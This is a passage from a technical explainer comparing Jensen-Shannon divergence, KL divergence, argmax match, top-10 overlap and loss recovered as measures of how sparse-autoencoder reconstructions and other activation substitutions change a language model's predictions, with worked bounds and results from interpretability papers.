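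Dividing by 0.693 converts a JSD from nats to bits, whether it is a single value or an average. If only the average of the square roots is reported, however, squaring it doesn't recover the average JSD. For example, if half the positions have a JSD of 0 and half have 0.16, the average JSD is 0.08, but the average of the square roots is 0.2, which gives 0.04 when squared.

### Does a substitution experiment need a symmetric measure?

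Some experiments give no reason to treat either distribution as the reference. *LESS Is More* (Mohamed, Shang and Vazirgiannis, 2026) studies diffusion language models, which start with a row of blanks and fill them in over many steps. Its method fills a blank when confidence in the top token is high, that token has stayed the same over recent steps, and the distribution has almost stopped changing. The method uses JSD to check the last condition because the comparison should not depend on which step is the reference. JSD's fixed scale also makes it easier to use one cutoff across models and tasks.

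Symmetry is a weak argument for JSD in a substitution experiment, because the original run is the reference. The aim is to find out how well the substituted run's distribution, q, reproduces the original run's distribution, p, so it is reasonable for a measure to treat the two differently. KL(p, q) weights each token by its probability in the original run and rises steeply when the substitution makes a previously plausible token very unlikely. It is also directly related to language-model loss.

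JSD's upper limit is a better reason to use it, since experimenters usually average over thousands of positions. Suppose 999 positions have a KL divergence of 0.02 nats and one has 15. That one position raises the average by 75%, to 0.035. If the 999 positions instead have a JSD of 0.005, the maximum possible JSD at the last position raises the average by only 14%. An average KL can therefore reflect a few extreme positions more than the typical one.

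Rounding can also make KL infinite. In theory, softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, but float16, a common 16-bit number format, can't store positive values much below 0.00000006. A probability of 0.00000001 becomes zero, and the KL divergence at that position becomes infinite. Computing with log probabilities in a more precise format avoids this, but KL can still be very large.

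Yan, Wu and Le (2026) chose JSD for these reasons in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, which studies how hints about a user's race, gender or age change a model's film recommendations. They paired each hinted conversation with a neutral one on the same topic, then copied the last token's activation from the hinted run into the neutral run, one layer at a time. The first token of a culturally specific film title may be quite likely after the hints and almost impossible without them. KL can then become arbitrarily large, while JSD stays bounded.

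They divide the JSD that remains after copying the activation by the JSD between the hinted and neutral runs, then subtract the result from 1 to get a score. A score near 1 means that the copied activation reproduced nearly all of the hints' effect on the next token. They add 0.005 to the denominator because the ratio could otherwise be extreme in conversations where the hints barely mattered.

### A token that disappears

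The upper limit that keeps JSD stable also makes it insensitive to large drops in the probability of unlikely tokens. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.01 in the original run and the substitution cuts it to 0.00000001, a millionth as much. The token then contributes 0.01 × ln(1,000,000) = 0.138 nats to KL(p, q), but only about 0.0035 nats to JSD, roughly one-fortieth as much.

The table gives the divergence of the whole distribution for cuts of different sizes to one token's probability, assuming that the other tokens share the lost probability in proportion to their original probabilities. Their gains lower KL slightly, so the total in the fourth row is 0.128 rather than 0.138.

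| Token's probability after substitution (0.01 before) | KL(p, q), nats | JSD, nats | KL ÷ JSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.0019 | 0.0004 | 4.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.014 | 0.0021 | 6.6 |
| 0.0001 | 0.036 | 0.0032 | 11 |
| 0.00000001 | 0.128 | 0.0035 | 37 |
| 0 | infinite | 0.0035 | – |

JSD has almost reached its final value by the third row. Once a token has lost 99% of its probability, losing the rest barely changes JSD, while KL keeps rising by about 0.023 nats for every further tenfold cut. For ordinary text, it is often sensible for JSD to level off like this, because nobody sampling from the model would notice whether a token's chance was one in ten thousand or one in a hundred million.

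JSD can be small even when an unlikely token's probability changes by a large factor, which matters when that token is the one the researcher cares about. For example, a model might have a 1% chance of starting its reply to a dangerous request with a word that leads it to comply. Over a million such requests, it would comply about 10,000 times. A reconstruction that cuts this chance to one in a hundred million has removed the behaviour almost completely, yet the JSD at that position is only 0.0035 nats, which a researcher could easily mistake for noise. Argmax match would be perfect, and top-10 overlap would lose at most one token in ten.

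KL(p, q) is much more sensitive to this loss, but it is not very sensitive to the reverse. If the harmful word has a probability of 0.00000001 in the original run and 0.01 in the substituted run, KL(p, q) is only 0.010 nats, while KL(q, p) is 0.128 and JSD is again 0.0035. Neither direction of KL is sensitive to both losing and gaining a rare token. A researcher who knows which continuation matters can compare its probability in the two runs.

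### Small changes and very large ones

When every token's probability changes by only a small fraction, JSD is about a quarter of KL in either direction:

KL ≈ ½ Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)² / pᵢ

JSD ≈ ⅛ Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)² / pᵢ

The sum is a version of the chi-squared distance from statistics, and Endres and Schindelin give its square root as an approximation to their metric. For small changes, KL and JSD rank reconstructions in nearly the same order and differ mainly in scale, so a JSD of 0.01 and a KL of 0.04 indicate changes of about the same size.

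Measured ratios of KL to JSD are fairly close to four. *The Geometry of Language Model Logits* fits a curve to a model's highest logits and extends it to approximate the rest. It compares the true and approximated distributions at 39,520 positions in ten books. With 100 exact logits, the average KL is 0.0731 and the average JSD is 0.0215, a ratio of 3.4. With 500, they are 0.0266 and 0.0083, a ratio of 3.2. KL(p, q) falls below four times JSD when tokens gain probability by a large factor, so the curve probably makes many unlikely tokens too likely.

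Near its maximum, JSD flattens out. If the original run is certain of one token and the substitution moves half of that probability to another token, JSD is 0.216 nats. If the first token keeps only 10% of the probability, JSD is 0.526. At 1% it is 0.665, and at 0.01% it is 0.693, the maximum to three decimal places. Over the same range, KL(p, q) rises from 0.69 to 9.21 nats, increasing by the same amount each time the first token's probability falls tenfold.

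JSD is therefore a poor way to rank bad reconstructions. If one reconstruction leaves the right token at 1% and another leaves it at 0.01%, their JSDs differ by only 4%, even though the first probability is a hundred times the second. KL still separates the two. Using JSD can therefore hide progress when researchers are developing a tool whose early versions all wreck the predictions.

### Comparing JSD and KL on the same task

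Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, tried both JSD and KL divergence in an experiment that didn't involve reconstructions. They wanted to measure how much work a model does on each token. They multiplied the activation at every layer by the unembedding matrix, as if the model had stopped there, and compared the resulting distribution with the final one. They call a token "deep-thinking" if its JSD from the final prediction first falls to 0.5 in roughly the last 15% of layers.

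Chen and colleagues then tested whether answers with a larger share of such tokens were more often correct. They sorted sampled answers into five groups by that share and correlated the share with each group's accuracy. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on two sets of competition maths problems, the correlations were 0.87 and 0.90 using JSD, and −0.70 and 0.41 using KL.

This is weaker evidence for JSD than it looks, because Chen and colleagues kept the same settings for KL, including the cutoff of 0.5, although KL values are usually several times larger. The flattening example has a JSD of 0.149 nats and a KL of 0.551, so the same cutoff would treat the prediction as settled under JSD and unsettled under KL. A separate cutoff for KL might have produced a better correlation. Each correlation was also based on only five groups.

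Chen and colleagues suggest another cause, that the flat predictions of early layers can make KL artificially small, but this is unlikely given the direction of KL they used. If the final layer is certain of one token and an early layer spreads its probability evenly over 200,000 tokens, the KL of the final prediction from the early one is ln 200,000, or 12.2 nats. The experiment is good evidence that KL can't replace JSD without a new cutoff, but doesn't establish that KL is the worse measure.

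The same paper shows why authors should name their units. Chen and colleagues also tried a cutoff of 0.75. JSD never exceeds 0.693 in nats, so every token would have counted as settled at the first layer. Their values must therefore be in bits, and their cutoff of 0.5 corresponds to 0.347 nats. Someone who repeated the experiment with a cutoff of 0.5 nats would be using a cutoff 44% higher.

### How much of the vocabulary matters?

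A full distribution has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries at every position, but a few of them often account for most of the JSD. When Yan and colleagues inspected conversations in which the hints had a large effect, the top 20 tokens accounted for over 90% of the JSD, in vocabularies of 33,000 to 152,000 tokens. Most of these 20 began titles associated with the hinted identity and were not common function words. Listing the tokens that contribute most can therefore show which predictions changed, while the JSD itself measures the size of the overall change.

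These cases had a high JSD and a narrow task, in which the next token had to begin a film title. A small JSD at an ordinary position could come from differences spread over many more tokens. For example, the errors of the fitted curve in *The Geometry of Language Model Logits* all lie below the top 100 logits.

If most of the JSD comes from a few tokens, experimenters can save storage by keeping only those. Mohamed and colleagues combine the lists of the K most likely tokens under p and under q, treat all the remaining tokens as one token with their total probability, and compute JSD over this shortened vocabulary. If they used only p's list, a token that is likely under q but not under p would be grouped with the remaining tokens.

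Merging tokens can lower JSD but never raise it. In the coin-flip reading, the observer now sees "some other token" in place of the exact one and so can't learn more than before. The possible shortfall also has a limit:

full JSD − shortened JSD ≤ r ln 2

where r is the average of the remainder's probability under p and under q. If the remainder holds 5% in both runs, the shortened JSD is too low by at most 0.035 nats. An experimenter can work this out from the stored numbers without going back to the full distributions.

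The lists need to be longer when the probabilities fall more slowly. *The Geometry of Language Model Logits* finds that a token's logit drops roughly in proportion to the logarithm of its rank, so its probability is roughly proportional to 1/rankᵅ. The average α was between about 1.4 and 1.7 for the trained models it tested. If the whole vocabulary followed this rule exactly, tokens below the top 10 would hold about 13% to 31% of the probability, those below the top 100 about 3% to 12%, and those below the top 500 about 1% to 6%. Individual positions vary widely, but the estimate suggests that ten tokens are too few to approximate JSD closely, while several hundred are usually enough.

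Storing only the top logits and the fitted curve would lose information needed to compare p and q. The curve describes how probability falls with rank but doesn't record which token has which rank, so it would stay the same if a substitution swapped the 600th token with the 6,000th. It therefore can't show whether p and q favour the same unlikely tokens. The approximation error may also be larger than the effect under study. With 500 exact logits, the average JSD between the true distribution and its approximation was between 0.006 and 0.009 for all four models, and a good reconstruction could itself have a JSD below 0.009.

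Leaving out the remainder is a worse shortcut. The stored probabilities no longer add up to 1, and SciPy's function automatically rescales them so that they do. Suppose the listed tokens hold 90% of the probability in the original run and 60% in the substituted run, with the same relative proportions in both. After rescaling, the two lists are identical and the JSD is 0. Including the remainder as a single token gives a JSD of 0.063 nats.

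## When the three metrics disagree, what has happened to the predictions?

Argmax match, top-10 overlap and JSD often disagree at the same position, and the combination of results usually shows how the substitution changed the predictions. However, a small JSD rules out a change in the top token if that token had a large lead, because too little probability has moved to displace it.

### What a small JSD guarantees

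The limits come from total variation distance (TV), the amount of probability that moved. With JSD in nats,

TV² / 2 ≤ JSD ≤ TV × ln 2

The lower bound follows from Pinsker's inequality, by which KL(p, m) is at least 2 × TV(p, m)². The midpoint m lies halfway between p and q, so its TV from each is half the TV between p and q. KL(p, m) is therefore at least 2 × (TV/2)², or TV²/2. The same holds for KL(q, m), so JSD, the average of the two, is also at least TV²/2.

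The upper bound, JSD ≤ TV × ln 2, can be proved token by token. Let x be the fraction of a token's combined probability, pᵢ + qᵢ, that comes from p. The token contributes ½(pᵢ + qᵢ)(ln 2 − h(x)) to JSD, where h(x) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability x. The function h is concave and rises from 0 at x = 0 to ln 2 at x = ½, then falls back to 0 at x = 1, so it lies on or above the straight lines joining those three points. Therefore ln 2 − h(x) is at most |2x − 1| ln 2, and the token contributes at most ½|pᵢ − qᵢ| ln 2. Summing over the vocabulary gives TV × ln 2.

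In the flattening example, TV is 0.50, so JSD must lie between 0.125 and 0.347, and its value of 0.149 is near the bottom of that range. JSD reaches the top of the range when every token whose probability changes has zero probability in one of the two runs.

Both bounds also hold for averages over many positions. When *The Geometry of Language Model Logits* keeps the top 100 logits and approximates the rest, the average TV of 0.0715 allows an average JSD from 0.0026 to 0.0496. The measured average JSD is 0.0215, about eight times the minimum. Uneven errors explain part of the gap, since a few badly affected positions raise the average JSD more than the average TV. Large proportional errors in unlikely tokens would explain the rest.

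To get from TV to the top token, suppose that token A leads in the original run by a margin M, and that a different token, B, leads in the substituted run. The substitution has closed a gap of at least M by lowering A, raising B or both. The changes to these two tokens add up to at least M, and TV is half the sum of all the changes, so TV is at least M/2. The lower bound on JSD, rearranged, says that TV is at most √(2 × JSD). The top token therefore can't change if

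M > 2√(2 × JSD)

With a JSD of 0.01 nats, the top token cannot change at any position where its probability exceeds the runner-up's by more than 0.283. For example, it stays the same if the top two probabilities are 0.60 and 0.30, but might change if they are 0.40 and 0.30. The required margin falls to 0.089 at a JSD of 0.001 and rises to 0.894 at 0.1. At 0.125 nats or more, the required margin is at least 1, so the top token is not guaranteed to stay the same at any position.

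This rule is almost exact when two tokens hold all the probability. If they start at 0.641 and 0.359, a margin of 0.283, a JSD of 0.0102 is enough to make them equal. If the top two tokens together hold only half the probability, closing the same margin takes roughly twice the JSD, so the rule is conservative for spread-out predictions.

The margin in the rule is the difference between the top two tokens' probabilities, which can't be calculated from their difference in logits alone. A lead of 2 logits gives a margin of 0.76 if the top two tokens hold all the probability, but only 0.086 if the top token has a probability of 0.10. The JSD must also be measured at the same position as the margin. An average JSD of 0.01 can mean that a tenth of the positions have a JSD of 0.1 and the rest have a JSD of 0. At the positions with a JSD of 0.1, the rule guarantees that the top token stays the same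 only when its margin exceeds 0.894.

A similar rule holds for top-10 overlap, but it guarantees much less. A token stays in the top ten if its original probability exceeds that of the eleventh token by more than 2√(2 × JSD). At a JSD of 0.01 nats, no more than three tokens can have such a lead, because four would need a total probability above 1. The rule guarantees an overlap of 1 only if the tenth token has this lead. That token's probability can't exceed 0.1, so JSD must be below 0.00125 nats.

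### Why a matching top token guarantees so little

Argmax match puts almost no limit on JSD. Suppose the original run gives one token all the probability, and the substituted run spreads its probability almost evenly over GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, with the same token very slightly ahead. The top token matches, yet JSD is 0.693 nats, its maximum to three decimal places. The top token only needs more probability than any other token, and with tens of thousands of tokens, that can be almost none.

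Adding full top-10 overlap doesn't help, since the other nine tokens on the original list could also be only very slightly ahead of the rest. Knowing the top token's probability in both runs does help. If the runs share a top token and both give it at least 0.9, then p and q have at least 0.9 of their probability in common, so TV is at most 0.1 and JSD is at most 0.069. If both give it at least 0.5, JSD is at most 0.347.

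### Reading the combination of scores

The table applies the three metrics to the example distributions from the preceding sections and to one new case. In the new case, one token has probability 0.40 in both runs, but nine other tokens share the remaining 0.60 in the original run and a different nine do in the substituted run.

| Example | Argmax match | Top-10 overlap | JSD, nats | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
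| Flattening | 1 | 1.0 | 0.149 | Same choice, but the model lost confidence in it (or gained confidence, if the runs were reversed) |
| Near tie | 0 | 1.0 | 0.00008 | Two almost equally likely tokens changed places |
| Reshuffled tail | 1 | 0.1 | 0.00002 | Very unlikely tokens crossed the cutoff for the top ten |
| Top two reversed | 0 | 1.0 | 0.583 | Same candidates, different choice |
| New alternatives | 1 | 0.1 | 0.416 | Same first choice, different alternatives |

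The reshuffled tail and the new alternatives have identical rank scores, but JSD is about 20,000 times as high for the new alternatives. In the reshuffled tail, the top token has a probability of 0.97 in both runs, so at most 0.03 of the probability can move. The upper bound therefore limits JSD to 0.021 nats, however the substitution rearranges the rest. When overlap is low, it is worth checking JSD before concluding that the reconstruction has lost the model's alternatives.

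JSD also separates a near tie from a reversal of the top two, which have the same rank scores.

JSD is symmetric, so in the first row it can't show whether the model became more or less confident. Comparing the entropies of p and q shows which happened. In the flattening example, entropy rises from 0.43 to 1.28 nats, so the model became less confident.

None of the three scores depends on which token is correct. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* adds one that does, based on the correct answer's margin in logits over its strongest competitor. After copying attention outputs from the run with the reasoning prompt into the run without it, the paper reports a margin recovery ratio:

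(margin after patching − margin without the reasoning prompt) / (margin with the reasoning prompt − margin without it)

A ratio of 1 means that patching restored the whole difference in margin. The paper pairs this ratio with JSD because the whole distribution could move towards the reasoning run without the correct answer gaining on its strongest competitor. The equivalent for an SAE or NLA would be to measure how much the substitution changes the correct answer's margin.

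The diagnoses apply to single positions and can be wrong for averages. An average JSD of 0.03 could come from a slight loss of confidence at every position, or from a JSD of 0.6 at one position in twenty and no change at the others. An argmax match of 95% is consistent with both, but the mismatches would be near ties in the first case and reversals in the second.

### Argmax match and divergence measured together

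In *TRAIL-UKB*, Antal, Csutora and colleagues (2026) measured argmax match and KL divergence on actual SAE reconstructions. Their model has only two layers and 2.2 million parameters, and it works on medical histories instead of text. Its vocabulary of 1,133 tokens is mostly diagnosis codes, and it learned to fill in hidden codes in the records of about 500,000 people in the UK Biobank, a health study. Antal and colleagues trained one SAE per layer, replaced that layer's outputs with reconstructions, and evaluated the predictions on 100,000 tokens.

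| | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Variance left unexplained | 0.088% | 0.288% |
| Argmax match | 98.6% | 98.1% |
| KL(p, q) | 0.0070 | 0.0214 |

The two reconstructions have nearly equal argmax match rates, but the second has three times the KL divergence and about three times the unexplained variance. A researcher who looked only at the match rates would miss most of the difference.

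The match rates may be high partly because some positions are easy to predict. The 100,000 tokens include markers for the start and end of a record, which are probably easy. The model's own top choice is right only 18.3% of the time on hidden diagnoses, so the match rate there could be lower.

Tao and colleagues recorded JSD and changes in the top token at the same positions in their layer-skipping experiments, which involve no reconstructions. The last column of the table gives the square root of the average JSD.

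| Model | Stage of training | Top token changed | JSD, nats | √JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Early | 29.0% | 0.0723 | 0.269 |
| Pythia-160M | End | 36.9% | 0.1216 | 0.349 |
| OLMo-2 7B | Early | 14.6% | 0.0233 | 0.153 |
| OLMo-2 7B | End | 13.1% | 0.0180 | 0.134 |

The share of changed top tokens and JSD moved in the same direction in each model, but JSD changed more. In Pythia, the share rose by 27% and JSD by 68%. In OLMo, the share fell by 10% and JSD by 23%.

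Most of this difference comes from how the two metrics scale. For small changes, JSD grows with the square of the amount of probability that moves. The top token changes only where its margin is smaller than the movement, so if small margins of every size are about equally common, the number of changed tokens grows in proportion to the movement. Mismatches should then grow in proportion to the square root of JSD. They follow it closely here: in Pythia, mismatches rise by 27% and the square root of JSD by 30%, while in OLMo they fall by 10% and 12%.

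In all four rows, the mismatch rate is also within 8% of √JSD itself, but this does not hold in general. Dividing Antal and colleagues' KL values by four gives rough JSDs of 0.0017 and 0.0053, with square roots of 0.042 and 0.073. Their mismatch rates of 1.4% and 1.9% are only about a third and a quarter of those square roots, perhaps because near ties are rarer at the positions they tested. Taking the square root is still useful when comparing two reconstructions on the same text, because a fourfold difference in JSD might go with only twice as many changed top tokens.

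A high match rate can also accompany a large average divergence. A 2026 experiment, which involved no reconstruction, compared a model fine-tuned to give bad medical advice with the model it came from. On questions unrelated to medicine, the two chose the same top token 83% of the time, but the average KL was 0.76. If their predictions had been identical wherever the top tokens matched, the average KL over the other 17% would have been about 4.5. So either some of the mismatches were extreme, or many predictions with the same top token had also changed substantially.

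### Top-10 overlap and task accuracy

*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) reports top-10 overlap alongside KL. The experiment takes an activation from a sentence that uses a word in one sense and puts it into the model's run on a sentence that uses the word in another. Overlap is the share of the ten most likely next tokens that are also in the top ten for the sentence the activation came from. For words with related senses in GPT-2 small, overlap rose from 0.34–0.41 in early layers to 0.71–0.78 in middle layers and 0.94–0.97 in late layers.

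Some of that rise is inevitable, because the second sentence has less influence on the prediction when fewer layers remain after the swap. After the last layer, the inserted activation alone determines the prediction. A reconstruction inserted at a late layer has the opposite problem, because fewer layers remain to correct its errors. Even with the overlaps seen at late layers, the top token can differ while the candidates stay almost the same, as in the reversal example, so overlap should be reported with a measure that uses probabilities.

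Despite its similar name, Recall@10 can't stand in for top-10 overlap, because it compares activations with one another and involves no next-token predictions. *exploring generalization in nla s*, an open replication of the NLA on Qwen2.5-7B, reports it together with cosine similarity and FVE. Recall@10 measures how often the right activation is among a reconstruction's ten best matches from a pool of 500. It exceeds 0.40 from layer 10 to layer 25, compared with 0.02 for random guessing, even though the verbalizer was trained only on layer 20. This is good evidence that the descriptions carry information about individual texts.

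Even when researchers run the model on its reconstructed activations, an average over ordinary text can conflict with a test of one particular choice. Deshpande trained three pairs of SAEs on GPT-2 small. In each pair, one SAE minimised ordinary reconstruction error, and the other was also trained to preserve whatever a newly fitted linear readout could recover from the activations. On 2,048 passages of web text, average KL was 1% to 2.6% lower with the second SAE's reconstructions than with the first's.

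Deshpande then tested the same SAEs on 2,048 prompts in which the model has to choose between two names. A typical prompt of this kind is "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary". The second SAE was less accurate in all three pairs, by 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points. It also distorted the difference between the two names' logits more.

The results are compatible because the two tests used different text. Choices between names make up a small part of web text, so an SAE can do slightly better on the average passage while damaging the information the model needs to make those choices. The link between JSD and the top token holds at each individual position, so a low average JSD on web text guarantees nothing about the prompts with names.

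## Do these metrics catch errors that reconstruction error and language-model loss miss?

Comparing p and q can reveal errors that barely affect reconstruction error or language-model loss. Reconstruction error doesn't measure how later layers use the activation. Loss depends on those layers, but only through the probability of the token that comes next in the text. Most experiments on these weaknesses used KL(p, q) instead of JSD. For small changes, KL(p, q) is about four times as large as JSD.

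### Errors of the same size

Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, tested whether the size of an SAE's error predicts its effect on GPT-2 small. For each activation, Gurnee picked a random point as far away as the SAE's reconstruction, so that both had the same squared error, and substituted each in a separate run. Over 2 million tokens, the average KL was 2.2 to 4.5 times as high for the reconstructions, depending on the layer. Loss also rose two to four times as much, so in this case it detected the difference too. For SAEs trained on attention outputs, which are only one part of what the residual stream carries, the KL ratio was 0.9 to 1.7.

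Gurnee found that the gap was not explained by SAEs' tendency to return vectors that are too short. The gap also did not come only from related errors building up across positions, because substituting at a single position still gave more than twice the KL of a random point. When Gurnee compared individual reconstructions with 500 random points each, some had about the same effect as a typical random point and many had a far larger one.

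Later work suggests that random points were too easy a comparison. A random direction spreads the error evenly over all 768 dimensions, whereas real activations vary much more along some directions than others. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim repeated the test with errors along the difference between two real activations, or between two random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real ones. At layer 6, these errors changed the predictions about as much as SAE errors of the same length. They matched less closely at some other layers, so the new baseline explains much of Gurnee's result but perhaps not all of it. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) also found that GPT-2 is more sensitive to shifts towards real activations than to shifts in random directions.

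SAE errors may therefore be no worse than other realistic errors. But whichever baseline is fairer to SAEs, two errors with the same squared error can still differ by a factor of up to 4.5 in how much they change the predictions.

SAE errors are also systematic. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of the error vector and over 90% of its length. Larger and smaller SAEs mostly reconstruct the same contexts poorly, so a larger SAE can have a lower average error and still do badly on the hardest contexts.

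### Training on predictions instead of distance

If squared error is a poor guide to the effect on predictions, an SAE trained on that effect should preserve predictions better. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs for GPT-2 small to minimise the KL divergence between the predictions of the original and substituted runs. The basic objective also penalised using many dictionary entries, but had no squared-error term. With the same number of active entries per token, these SAEs increased the language model's loss by less than 45% as much as standard SAEs did. At a loss increase of about 0.145 nats, a KL-trained SAE used about 28 active entries per token, compared with 69 for a standard SAE.

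The KL-trained SAE left activations in later layers much further from the originals than the standard SAE did. Lee and Heimersheim found that moving an activation in the direction of a KL-trained SAE's error had little effect on the predictions until it had moved a distance of about 50, well over half the typical distance between two real activations at that layer. Squared error can therefore overstate how much an error affects the predictions, as well as understate it.

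In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) got much of the same benefit with less compute by training SAEs on squared error as usual, then switching to an equal mix of squared error and KL for the last 25 million training tokens, a few per cent of a typical run. This cut the rise in loss by 20% to 50%. Small trainable corrections to the SAE or the language model also helped, but combining them with KL training added little, probably because they corrected the same error. A rank-2 correction, which can act along only two directions, achieved more than half the improvement from full KL training. A standard SAE's effect on loss may therefore come largely from a small part of its error that training on squared error does little to remove.

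A similar mismatch appears without any change in the training objective. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Qwen3-1.7B with a target of either 80 or 160 active entries per token. The higher target made little difference to the FVE but generally brought the substituted run's loss closer to the original's.

### Why loss recovered is usually close to 1

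Language-model loss at a position is −ln q(y), where y is the token that actually comes next. Researchers often report the average as loss recovered:

loss recovered = (L_deleted − L_substituted) / (L_deleted − L_original)

L_original and L_substituted are the losses of the original and substituted runs. L_deleted is the loss when the experimenter sets the activation to zero. Some experimenters replace it with the mean activation, which usually raises the loss less and so gives lower scores. A reconstruction that does no better than deletion scores 0, and a perfect copy scores 1.

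Suppose the original loss is 3.0 nats, deletion raises it to 12.0, and substitution raises it to 3.45. Loss recovered is (12.0 − 3.45) / (12.0 − 3.0) = 0.95, even though a rise of 0.45 nats means that the substituted run typically gives the correct token a 36% lower probability. The score is high because deleting an activation can make a model's predictions worse than guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, which gives a loss of 10.8.

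Real SAEs show the same compression of the scale. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary SAE at each of the 16 layers of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The table gives their results for three layers, along with the typical fall in the correct token's probability, calculated from the rise in loss.

| Layer | Rise in loss, nats | Loss recovered | Typical fall in the correct token's probability |
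|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.070 | 0.989 | 7% |
| 11 | 0.114 | 0.981 | 11% |
| 15 | 0.389 | 0.945 | 32% |

The rise in loss is more than five times as large at layer 15 as at layer 3, but loss recovered differs by only 0.044.

The rise in loss looks much worse when expressed as an equivalent reduction in training compute. According to the research group EleutherAI, Gao and colleagues estimated that substituting their GPT-4 SAE's reconstructions raised loss as much as training GPT-4 with 90% less compute would have.

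Researchers still use loss recovered to test whether a reconstruction can replace the original activation. *Beyond Redundancy* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) cites high scores on it as evidence that its SAE for GPT-2 achieves "functional faithfulness". A high score shows that the reconstruction is far better than removing the activation, but the rise in loss is more informative about the size of the remaining error.

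### Gains and losses that cancel

Even with the plain rise in loss, a better prediction at one position can still offset a worse one elsewhere. The table shows an example with three positions and a vocabulary of three tokens. The correct token comes first in each list.

| Original run, p | Substituted run, q | Change in loss, nats | JSD, nats | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20, 0.60, 0.20 | 0.40, 0.45, 0.15 | −0.693 | 0.024 | Same |
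| 0.40, 0.45, 0.15 | 0.20, 0.60, 0.20 | +0.693 | 0.024 | Same |
| 0.20, 0.70, 0.10 | 0.20, 0.10, 0.70 | 0 | 0.253 | Different |
| Average | | 0 | 0.100 | Argmax match 67% |

The average loss doesn't change, so loss recovered is exactly 1, although every prediction has changed. The correct token's probability doubles at the first position and halves at the second, so the changes in loss cancel. At the third, the correct token keeps its probability while the two wrong tokens trade places. Gurnee notes in a footnote that if the correct token's probability stays the same at every position, loss recovered is perfect even if all the top tokens are different. JSD is never negative, so its values at different positions can't cancel.

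Cancellation is less of a problem over a large amount of text than the table might suggest. Suppose that real text followed the original run's predictions, so that a token with probability 0.2 under p really came next 20% of the time. The expected rise in loss at each position would then be

Σ pᵢ (ln pᵢ − ln qᵢ) = KL(p, q)

If the original run's next-token distribution p were a perfect predictor, the rise in loss would match the KL when both are averaged over enough positions. They differ because p is imperfect. For example, if the original run gives a token too much probability and the substitution takes some away, KL rises but loss can fall.

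One commenter on Gurnee's post defended language-model loss because a good explanation may not need to preserve every probability. If the substitution makes the correct token much less likely, it has probably damaged something worth explaining, whereas changes among wrong tokens may be noise. Loss is a reasonable choice for someone who only wants to explain what a model gets right, but a poor one for studying mistakes. The commenter conceded that researchers might want to explain cases in which a model is confidently wrong.

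### When the substituted run predicts better than the original

Zeng and colleagues report an SAE, ScopeSAE, that does well on loss but poorly on KL. Most SAEs rebuild activations from one fixed layer, but ScopeSAE chooses a layer for each token. It uses gradients to estimate where the activation contributes most to the probability of the next token, then rebuilds the activation at that layer. On Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, substituting these reconstructions *lowered* loss by 0.20 nats. Loss recovered was 1.03, higher than a perfect copy would score. But ScopeSAE's KL was several times that of a standard TopK SAE or of RouteSAE, an earlier method that also chooses among layers.

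| SAE | Change in loss, nats | Published KL | KL per token if summed over 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScopeSAE | −0.20 | 495 | 0.97 |
| ScopeSAE after KL training | +0.07 | 98 | 0.19 |
| TopK | +0.10 | 109 | 0.21 |
| RouteSAE | +0.11 | 83 | 0.16 |

The published KL values are probably totals per sequence, because they are too large to be nats per token. An average of 495 nats per token would mean that the substituted run gave the tokens favoured by the original run probabilities of around e⁻⁴⁹⁵, yet its loss on real text was only 3.8 nats. The paper describes training code that adds up KL over all positions and divides by the number of sequences. If Zeng and colleagues computed their published results the same way, on the 512-token passages they used elsewhere, dividing by 512 gives the per-token values in the last column. This conversion is an inference, but the resulting values are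 plausible, and it doesn't affect the comparison between methods.

Zeng and colleagues attribute the high KL to sharper prediction rather than damage. They argue that ScopeSAE discards parts of the activation that interfere with the prediction, so more probability goes to the correct token. This necessarily moves q away from p and raises KL. To test this, they added back only the component of each discarded part that is perpendicular to the gradient of the correct token's log probability, and loss rose by 0.33 nats.

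ScopeSAE uses the correct next token when it chooses a layer, which could inflate its results. When Zeng and colleagues used the model's own top prediction instead, loss still fell by 0.21 nats. Applying the same choice of layer to ordinary SAEs raised loss by 0.08, so choosing the layer does not produce the improvement by itself.

However, the improvement was uneven. Loss fell by 0.44 nats where the original model's top token was correct and rose by 0.14 nats where it was wrong. The substitution seems to raise the probability the model gives to its original top token, whether or not that token is correct.

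Greater confidence can produce a fairly large KL. If the correct token's probability rises from 0.60 to 0.93 and the others shrink in proportion, loss falls by 0.44 nats and KL is 0.43. This KL is less than half of ScopeSAE's estimated average of 0.97, so either some positions changed much more or the substitution did something besides sharpening. Argmax match and entropy would help show which, because pure sharpening keeps the top token and lowers the entropy.

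Even if sharpening explains the whole difference, a reconstruction that improves the model is still not a copy of the original activation. Another of the paper's experiments supports this. Zeng and colleagues kept ScopeSAE's encoder fixed and trained its decoder further, with KL from the original run as part of the objective. KL fell by about 80%, which brought ScopeSAE's predictions about as close to the original ones as the TopK SAE's. The improvement in loss disappeared, and ScopeSAE's loss became slightly worse than the original model's, as the TopK SAE's was. Zeng and colleagues take this as evidence that the improvement depends on what ScopeSAE learned from its choice of layers. We would also expect this result if the improvement consisted of departures from the original model.

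Lower loss is the right criterion for someone who wants better predictions. But explaining why the model's prediction was uncertain at a particular position requires a reconstruction that preserves that uncertainty, and ScopeSAE does this worse than TopK.

### Rebuilding activations from descriptions of SAE entries

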